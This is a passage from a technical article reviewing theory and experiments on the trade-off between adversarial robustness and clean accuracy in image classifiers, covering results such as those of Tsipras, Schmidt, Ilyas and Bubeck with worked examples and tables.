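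4. Averaged over both classes, the classifier is therefore right on a share β of attacked inputs whose strong feature is right. By the same reasoning, it is right on a share α of attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under the attack is pβ + (1 − p)α.
5. Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + αp²/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is no smaller than the accuracy under attack. The clean error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

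With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of unaltered inputs. It does best under attack if all those errors fall on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. These make up 5% of all inputs, so β can be at most 0.2. Under attack, the classifier is then right on 20% of the inputs whose strong feature is right, so its robust accuracy is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

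| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with 96% clean accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |

A classifier can come close to this limit. If it follows the strong feature on a random 18% of inputs and the average of the weak features on the rest, it has 99% clean accuracy and about 17% robust accuracy.

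More data can't remove the conflict, because the proof covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution. The attacker also needs a smaller perturbation budget as the number of features grows. With 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, a mean of 0.054 per feature is enough for 99.87% clean accuracy, and an attacker with a budget of 0.11 can reverse the sign of that mean.

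Adversarial training finds the robust solution here. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear support vector machine on a version of the problem with slightly stronger weak features. Standard training gave it more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave the weak features no weight, which left both accuracies at p.

A similar pattern appeared in linear classifiers trained to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the class, while the robust classifier used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robust accuracy.

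### Does the attack change the true class?

The theorem counts the original class as correct no matter how strongly the altered input indicates the other class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition.

With the numbers above, a typical class +1 input has 100 weak features that point to class −1 after the attack, and one strong feature that points to class +1. Someone who knew the distribution but didn't know about the attack would put the odds at about three million to one in favour of class −1. By that standard, the Bayes classifier's new answer of −1 is reasonable, because the attack has changed the evidence.

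Photographs seem different, because a deer still looks like a deer after every pixel has changed by 3%. The theorem would describe photographs only if image classifiers gained accuracy from weak patterns that people don't use. Tsipras and colleagues argued that this is plausible. On some benchmarks, the best networks are more accurate than people, who are often cited as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Part of the networks' lead may come from patterns that an attacker can reverse.

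### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the conflict doesn't apply to image classification, because images from different classes are too far apart. An attacker can force an error on any classifier if one altered image lies within ε of two originals from different classes, which requires the originals to be within 2ε of each other. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

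| Data set | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (groups of similar ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, even the closest training images from different classes differ by about 54 of 255 brightness levels in at least one colour value, so changing every value in both images by up to 8 levels can't make them identical. Yang and colleagues excluded a few examples from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. They measured only ℓ∞ distances, so the table doesn't show whether the classes are far enough apart for the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which would need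 an ℓ2 distance above 1.

They then proved that whenever all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of size up to r. The classifier finds the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, and a change of size s alters each of these distances by at most s. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, a change of 0.031 would leave an image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

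The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used doesn't meet this condition, because a normally distributed feature can take any value, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues added that the theorem applies only when the budget is as large as the distance between the class means, while the usual image budgets are much smaller than the distances they measured. They concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

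That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support, because the theorem requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, and a data set contains only a few of those images. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the version with 100 weak features, two inputs from different classes are within 2ε, or 1.2, of each other only if every weak feature differs by less than 1.2. The probability of such a small difference is about 56% for one feature and about 10⁻²⁵ for all 100. The sample contains roughly 600 million pairs from different classes, so almost certainly none is that close. Yet no classifier can have both 99% accuracy and robust accuracy above 19% on new inputs from this distribution.

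Yang and colleagues also found that the distances between classes shrank when they assigned the labels at random, so images of the same class do cluster to some extent. They acknowledged that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution. They claimed that close pairs from different classes are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so a classifier should be able to do well on those sets.

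To show that a neural network can represent such a classifier, they trained networks with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on those images and 99.99% under attack. Networks of this kind can therefore fit a robust boundary around 10,000 given images, but the result doesn't show that any training method could find a boundary that also works for unseen images.

That difference can be large under ordinary adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, and it classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of the test images. Limited data and model size may account for much of that gap, and neither the separation theorem nor the result from the network also trained on the test images addresses these factors.

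### A robust error that penalises the true probabilities

Even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, the usual objective may not lead training towards it. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced the conflict to the way Mądry and colleagues defined robust error. In terms of probabilities, that definition is

the average over x of: the maximum over x′ near x of D(true probabilities at x, network's probabilities at x′)

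where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they agree. The attacker moves the input to x′, but the target stays at x. The objective therefore pushes the network towards the same probabilities everywhere within the budget, even if the true probabilities change there.

If two equally common images lie within the attack budget of each other, an attacker can turn either into the other. The true probability of "deer" might be 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, perhaps because the second is blurred. A network that outputs these values has a large robust error, because the attacker can swap them. A network that outputs 0.75 for both has a smaller robust error, although neither output matches the true probability.

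| Network's probability of "deer" | Usual robust error | Error with a moving target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, the true values | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.75 for both | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The last column uses the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which Pang and colleagues proposed. It compares the network's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, so the target changes with the input. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities therefore always has zero error, and the best classifier for unaltered images is also the best robust one.

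Nobody knows the true probabilities at an attacked photograph, so SCORE can't be computed directly. Pang and colleagues showed that if D is replaced by a distance metric, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. In the two-image example, with the difference in the probability of "deer" as the distance, C is 0.3. The constant output of 0.75 has a usual robust error of 0.15, which is below C, and an error below C is a sign that the network's output is flatter than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional simulation, SCORE fell along with the usual error until that error reached C, and then SCORE began to rise.

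This explains a bias in the training objective better than it explains lost accuracy. Both networks in the example classify both images as a deer, so they have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues kept the usual test of robust accuracy because they assumed that the most probable class stays the same within the perturbation budget. Under that assumption, an attack never changes the Bayes classifier's answer, so robustness cannot conflict with accuracy. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues violates the assumption, because its attack makes the other class more probable.

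The flattening can still affect accuracy indirectly if a network with limited size and training data smooths away a boundary it should keep. A loss function based on this analysis improved clean accuracy in small CIFAR-10 networks by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that a trade-off remains in practice. Florian Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network trained to keep its output constant may also ignore changes that do alter the class.

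### How far the ideal boundary moves

If the most probable class does change within the budget of some inputs, the best robust classifier will differ from the Bayes classifier. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) calculated how far apart the two can be. They considered two-class problems and let the classifier assign any region of the input space to either class, so no network architecture restricted the shape of those regions.

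They measured the difference with the Hausdorff distance. For two regions, it is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. They proved two bounds on this distance within any bounded part of the input space:

- If the Bayes boundary may have corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε.
- If the boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε.

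Both bounds also assume that the probability densities of the two classes vary smoothly near the boundary, and that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The second assumption excludes broad regions where both classes are equally likely. For ℓ∞ attacks, the definition of a smooth boundary also allows some shapes with flat sides.

The different powers of ε come from balancing two kinds of error. An attacker can change the answer for any input within ε of the boundary, so the expected damage is roughly ε times the boundary's length. Shortening the boundary reduces that damage but misclassifies some unaltered inputs, which adds clean error. At a right-angled corner in the plane, rounding the tip over a length r reduces the damage in proportion to εr and adds clean error proportional to r³. These balance when r is proportional to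 √ε. On a smooth curve, moving a stretch of boundary by r adds clean error proportional to r², so the two balance when r is proportional to ε.

An earlier result by two of the three researchers had bounded the distance by a multiple of ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, ε^(1/(d + 2)) is about 0.999, so the bound is almost uninformative. The exponents in the new bounds don't depend on d, but the constants do. In the smooth case, the constant is typically proportional to d. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, d times ε is about 96. Two images can't differ by more than 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is informative only if the constant of proportionality is below about 0.01. Morris and colleagues also extended both bounds to finite samples, but even the weaker one would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ training images at this size and budget,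 ignoring constants.

"Geometric accuracy" measures the distance between boundaries, not the error rate. The number of errors caused by moving a boundary also depends on how many images lie in the region it crosses, so a large shift can cause few errors and a small one many. Under the theorem's assumptions, a small shift away from the Bayes boundary adds little expected error, because the two classes are almost equally likely just beside it. If the boundary is smooth and moves by at most a multiple of ε, the added clean error is at most of order ε² for each unit of boundary. Halving a small ε would therefore cut this bound to about a quarter. The bound can still be large if the boundary is very long, and nobody has measured the length of the Bayes boundary for photographs.

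### Bounds on the error rate

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compared a classifier's error under attack with the Bayes classifier's error on unaltered inputs. The difference is within a factor of two of the sum of two terms: the classifier's excess error over the Bayes classifier on unaltered inputs, and the probability that an input lies within the attack radius of one that the classifier labels differently. An accurate classifier can therefore be robust only if few inputs lie near its decision boundary.

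Small pockets of one class inside the other make it difficult for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. If the classifier keeps a pocket, an attacker can change its answer near the pocket's edges. If it erases the pocket, it misclassifies the unaltered inputs inside. Suppose the probability of a class changes at a limited rate as the input changes. In one dimension, erasing a pocket of width h then adds an error of order h² on unaltered inputs, while keeping it exposes inputs with a total probability of order r to attack, where r is the attack radius. With r = 0.01, erasing does less harm for pockets narrower than about 0.1, ignoring constants.

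Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, robustness reduces accuracy even for a classifier with complete knowledge of the distribution. They also calculated how the lowest achievable error under attack depends on the clean error allowed. In one case, the class probabilities change at a limited rate, and the share of inputs whose probability lies within t of one half can be as large as order √t. With unlimited data and r = 0.01, a classifier required to stay within about 0.1 percentage points of the Bayes accuracy may then have about 10 points of additional error under attack. Accepting a loss of about 3 points in clean accuracy reduces that additional error to about 3 points. These figures leave out constants and describe the least favourable distributions of this kind, so they aren't predictions for images.

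A flexible classifier can't always avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Morris and colleagues contrasted their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, and suggested that flexible ones can be robust with a precisely limited loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with that, since the loss shrinks to zero as the attack radius does. But at any fixed radius, some distributions still force a choice between the two kinds of accuracy.

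### Distributions, model classes and natural images

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one. The first, that accuracy and robustness conflict for some distributions, has been proved. Tsipras and colleagues gave one example, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves it for certain mixtures of two normal distributions. For these mixtures, even with unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest error under attack has a strictly higher clean error than the Bayes classifier.

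A conflict can also arise because the model class is too limited. Preetum Nakkiran constructed a problem in which every linear classifier with a clean error close to zero has an error close to 100% under attack. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of linear classifiers, and a more complex classifier, such as a larger network, may avoid it. A larger network would not avoid the conflict in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the proof applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as another result about linear classifiers.

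Researchers still don't know whether robustness and accuracy conflict for natural images, and the answer may differ between data sets. The conflict hardly appears on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. Yang and colleagues trained a network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its attacked version. The network classified 99.59% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.51% for the same network after standard training, and its accuracy under PGD was 98.73%.

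On CIFAR-10, robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would unavoidably reduce accuracy only if a noticeable share of images lay within 16/255 of possible images from another class. The midpoint of two such images would be within 8/255 of both. If people can still recognise every clear image after a change of that size, at least one of the two originals must have been ambiguous. Any unavoidable loss would then be limited to roughly the share of ambiguous images, which none of these studies measured.

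## Why does the loss appear in practice?

Even if a classifier could be both accurate and robust on photographs, adversarial training may fail to find it. Researchers have attributed the loss to small training sets, fragile patterns in the images, networks with too few parameters, and the shape of the function that training produces. The cause matters because more images would help in some of these cases and larger networks in others.

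### How many more examples does robustness need?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a problem in which a learner needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Each input is a list of d numbers, equal to θ for class +1 or −θ for class −1, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The learner doesn't know θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry of θ is about 1 in size, and σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

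The learner can estimate θ by flipping the signs of the class −1 examples and averaging all n examples. The average, w, equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each entry. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with w.

Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 4.5, and w comes from a single example. For a new input of class +1, the sum has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 1,180. Its sign is therefore right about 99.5% of the time, even with only one example.

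An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the sum by ε times the total absolute size of the weights in w. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and average about 3.7 in absolute size, so a budget of 0.5 lowers the sum by about 5,700 and accuracy falls to about 1%. Averaging twelve examples reduces the average size of the weights to about 1.3 and the attack's effect to about 2,000, which raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

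With n training examples, when noise dominates w, it adds about 0.8σ/√n to the size of each weight. The attack stays weaker than the signal only if ε times this amount is below about 1, so n must grow in proportion to ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, robustness requires on the order of ε²√d examples. One example is still enough for clean accuracy at any d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. After n examples, even an ideal learner has only a best guess at θ. If the attacker subtracts that guess from class +1 inputs and adds it to class −1 inputs, the learner can no longer tell the classes apart. The attack works as long as every entry of the guess is smaller than the budget, which holds until n is of order ε²√d/log d. This bound describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, and it can be weak for a particular dimension. With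 3,072 entries, σ = 4.5 and a single example, the largest entry of the guess is typically about 0.8, so the proof does not rule out robust learning from one example at a budget of 0.5.

The gap also depends on the distribution. When every entry of an input is exactly 1 or −1, a change smaller than 1 can't reverse a sign, so rounding each entry undoes the attack, and one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust MNIST network, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

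On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified every training image under attack, but only 47% of test images. These results help explain low robust accuracy, but not the loss of clean accuracy. In the Gaussian problem, a learner uses the same average w for clean and robust classification, so aiming for robustness does not lower its clean accuracy.

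### Correct extra examples can increase clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used linear regression to show that limited data can also make clean accuracy worse. In its setting, one linear function gives the right output for every input, altered or not, so a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. But many functions fit a small training set, and the learner picks the one whose weights have the smallest ℓ2 norm.

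Suppose the true output is 4x₁ + 4x₃, so x₂ has no effect. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 4. An altered version, (1, 1, 0), also has output 4, so its label is still correct. In new inputs, each entry has a mean of zero, and x₁ has a variance of 1 while x₂ has a variance of 10.

| Training examples | Learned weights (true weights 4, 0, 4) | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
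| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 4 | 16 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 4 | 44 |

The extra example shows only that the first two weights add up to 4, and the learner splits the total equally because that gives the smallest norm. The error in the first weight falls from 4 to 2, while the error in the second rises from 0 to 2. The second error affects predictions more because it multiplies the input that varies more.

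Raghunathan and colleagues derived the exact condition under which extra data causes this harm. Extra data never does harm if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the examples together determine every weight. The harm therefore disappears with enough data.

They illustrated the same effect with curves. If the true function is a staircase, a smooth curve through a few points is nearly a straight line, which follows the overall slope well. Adding altered copies of the training points forces the curve to be flat around each one. The smoothest curve that does this can be badly wrong between and beyond those points.

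On CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues used more labelled images. They took this as a sign that the loss might vanish with infinite data, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A robust WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images still lost accuracy. That result doesn't refute the idea that limited data causes the loss, because synthetic images may be less useful than real ones.

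The example depends on the learner's preference for small weights, and a different preference could have led it to the right function. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues) found that when data is scarce, the choice of preference matters more as perturbations grow.

### Robust overfitting

Standard networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, after they fit the training set perfectly. By contrast, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks' error under attack kept falling on the training images but at some point began to rise on the test images. In the table, "best" marks the point in training with the lowest test error under attack.

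| Images (ℓ∞ attack) | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error was lowest soon after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. Stopping there was enough for ordinary PGD training to match TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement. With the same architecture and attack, robust error was 42.3% for PGD training and 43.4% for the published TRADES network.

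Robust overfitting supports the view that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robustness. It doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy on that dataset, because clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. Stopping training early even lowers clean accuracy by about half a point. On ImageNet both errors rose, but the final figures are unreliable because clean error varied with a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five epochs.

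### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard networks are vulnerable because they use real patterns that small changes to an image can disrupt. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, and call it useful if it correlates with the class. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the class after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation.

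Standard training rewards the use of any predictive feature, robust or fragile, while adversarial training penalises reliance on the fragile ones. A robust network would then lose clean accuracy because it gives up the information in the fragile features, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each original image, they picked a second image at random, regardless of class, and altered its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations in its second-to-last layer for both images. They gave the altered image the original's label. Features that the robust network ignored came from the random image, so they no longer helped to predict the label. A network with standard training on this set had good clean accuracy and considerable robust accuracy on normal test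 images. When they built the set with a standard network instead, training on it gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

For the opposite test, the researchers altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels would look wrong. In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so every deer might be labelled "ship". They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

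| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. If it had learned to recognise deer by their visible shape, it would have called every test deer a ship and scored zero. It must have learned from the small alterations instead, and what it learned must also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

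Gabriel Goh objected that some robust information could leak into the first version through the alterations, and showed that this leak alone gives a little test accuracy. The leak can't explain the second version, where robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images, so fragile features don't account for all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to the weights of one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares the fragile patterns across different ways of training and disputes that they are real features.

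These experiments show that fragile features can be enough to classify many images, but they don't measure how much accuracy a robust network loses by ignoring those features. Robust features may carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which standard training produces a classifier that relies on a fragile feature, even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. In that problem, adversarial training finds the robust classifier without losing accuracy.

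### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proposed that networks may need far more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify an input change anywhere in the input space. A low value makes the function smooth. Suppose a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d input values, to an error clearly below the noise level. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

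√(nd / p)

A function whose error is below the noise level has memorised some of the noise. About n parameters are usually enough for that, but keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with n or d takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters, so the formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 2.1, ignoring constant factors. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters, which is more than nd for the original training set, but nd is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ for the 50 million synthetic images in its training data.

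The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property that in many dimensions a smooth function has almost the same value at nearly all inputs. Such a function rarely matches random labels of 1 and −1. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

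The theorem has three main assumptions, and later work has relaxed the first two:

- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, and their size is limited. Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves it for two layers without that limit, up to a logarithmic factor.
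- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Normal distributions qualify, but nobody has shown that photographs do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption, and then the restrictions on parameters too, but the resulting bounds can be much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports one that grows as n^(1/d), which is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10.
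- The labels contain noise. Without noise, a small family of functions might already include a smooth one that fits the data perfectly, so no minimum size would follow.

The figure of 1.5 × 10⁸ is therefore a guide to how network size should grow, not a threshold. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which multiplies the square root by less than 1/500. Images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which would reduce d. Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST and obtained an estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST rose from about 10% to 95% as networks grew to about 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison between their estimate and these results highly speculative.

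The original theorem concerns numerical outputs and squared error. For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant of the logits can mislead, because scaling up the logits raises it without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It again finds that a classifier needs about nd parameters to fit noisy labels and keep this distance large. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with the width of the network.

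Neither version of the law shows that robust networks must lose accuracy on new images. A classifier doesn't have to memorise noise to be accurate, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the law might not apply if training stops early. The Lipschitz constant also covers every possible input, while robust accuracy depends only on inputs within the perturbation budget of real images.

### Inserting constant pixels

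In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the shape of the loss function around each image. They spread the pixels of CIFAR-10 images over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. With a grid five times as wide and high, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. They argue that training makes the loss function rise steeply when the inserted pixels change, since those pixels never vary in the training data and nothing penalises a steep slope there.

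| Network and test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Expanded images | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Expanded images, inserted pixels reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that raising accuracy reduced robustness. But the original network had almost no robustness to lose, and accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.07 points. The attacker could also change the pixels inserted to expand the images, which the originals lack, so the two rows report robustness to different threats.

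Resetting the inserted pixels shows that the attack worked mainly through them. It doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels, because the attacker didn't account for the reset. An attacker who did would target only the original pixels. Even a simpler attack that ignored the reset and used half as many steps as PGD reduced accuracy after the reset to 60.02%. With a grid only twice as wide and high, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but accuracy under PGD after the reset was 0.01%. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't depend on moving the vulnerability into the inserted pixels.

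The larger grid may explain some of the gain. The network's first layer moves in steps of two pixels, which discards much more detail from a 32 × 32 image than from a 160 × 160 one. Bai and colleagues also used no adversarial training, so their experiment does little to explain why it lowers clean accuracy. The experiment does show that standard training can leave a network very sensitive in directions in which the data never varies.

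### Tests with certified networks

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an example that combines the shortage of data with the fragile features. Each input has many large entries, each randomly 1 or −1, and one tiny entry. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of the large entries, and the sign of the tiny entry also gives the class. A standard learner can classify every input correctly from the tiny entry alone. An attacker can erase that entry, so a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule one combination at a time.

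With 22 large entries, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Its clean accuracy is just as low if it ignores the tiny entry. If it were trained on every combination, it would reach 100% on both. The fragile feature causes a large loss of accuracy here only because there is too little data to learn the robust alternative.

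To see whether CIFAR-10 has similar features, Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the components and trained standard and 1-Lipschitz networks on the result. A 1-Lipschitz network's outputs can never change by more than its inputs do, which makes its robustness easy to certify. The certificates cover ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

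| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network classifies 85% of test images correctly from them alone. A small perturbation can overwhelm them, so a certified network gains almost nothing from them. This result supports the central claim of Ilyas and colleagues and doesn't rely on data built with adversarial examples.

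In the table, removing the same components lowers the standard network's accuracy only from 94% to 91%, because the other 512 carry much of the same information. Fragile features of this simple kind may therefore account for only a few points of lost accuracy, though there may be others among the first 512 components.

When trained without data augmentation, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with robustness certificates, but did much worse on test images. Too little capacity is therefore a poor explanation for their lower accuracy. The restrictions on the architecture weren't the cause either, since the same architecture reached 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy with one setting of the loss function, and 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

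The amount of data mattered much more. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, while longer training on the same images helped less and less. But collecting enough images to cover the space of images is infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimated from distances between images that CIFAR-10 has about 28 effective dimensions. At least 10³¹ training images would then be needed for a typical test image to have one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

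These experiments don't test adversarial training directly. The certified networks lose 16.4 points of clean accuracy, compared with a mean of 3.5 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track, even though that track allows perturbations more than three times as large. Much of the certified networks' loss probably comes from requiring a certificate. But the finding about capacity does extend to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because Schmidt and colleagues' network also fitted its training set under attack and failed on test images.

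The explanations differ in what they predict about more data and larger networks:

| Explanation | More training images | A larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | The loss shrinks, possibly to zero | No direct prediction |
| Fragile features | The loss shrinks only as far as robust features can replace them | No direct prediction |
| Too few parameters | The network needs more parameters if it also fits the added noise | The loss may shrink |
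| Steep slopes in unexplored directions | No change unless the new images vary in those directions | No direct prediction |

The evidence from CIFAR-10 best fits the first two rows. The two are compatible, since fragile features are easier to learn from 50,000 images than their robust replacements. Network size still matters. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust test error even when they overfitted, so extra parameters seem to help robustness carry over to new images, as well as helping the network fit the training images. More data may also increase the network size needed, as Prach and Lampert expected and as the law of robustness would suggest.

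## Which changes to training reduce the loss?

Many training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Plotting the two accuracies for each value of the setting gives a curve called the trade-off frontier. A new method may only reach a different point on the old curve, or it may move the curve, so that a network gains one kind of accuracy without losing the other. Telling these apart requires testing both methods with the same architecture, training data and attack, which many published comparisons don't do.

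### TRADES

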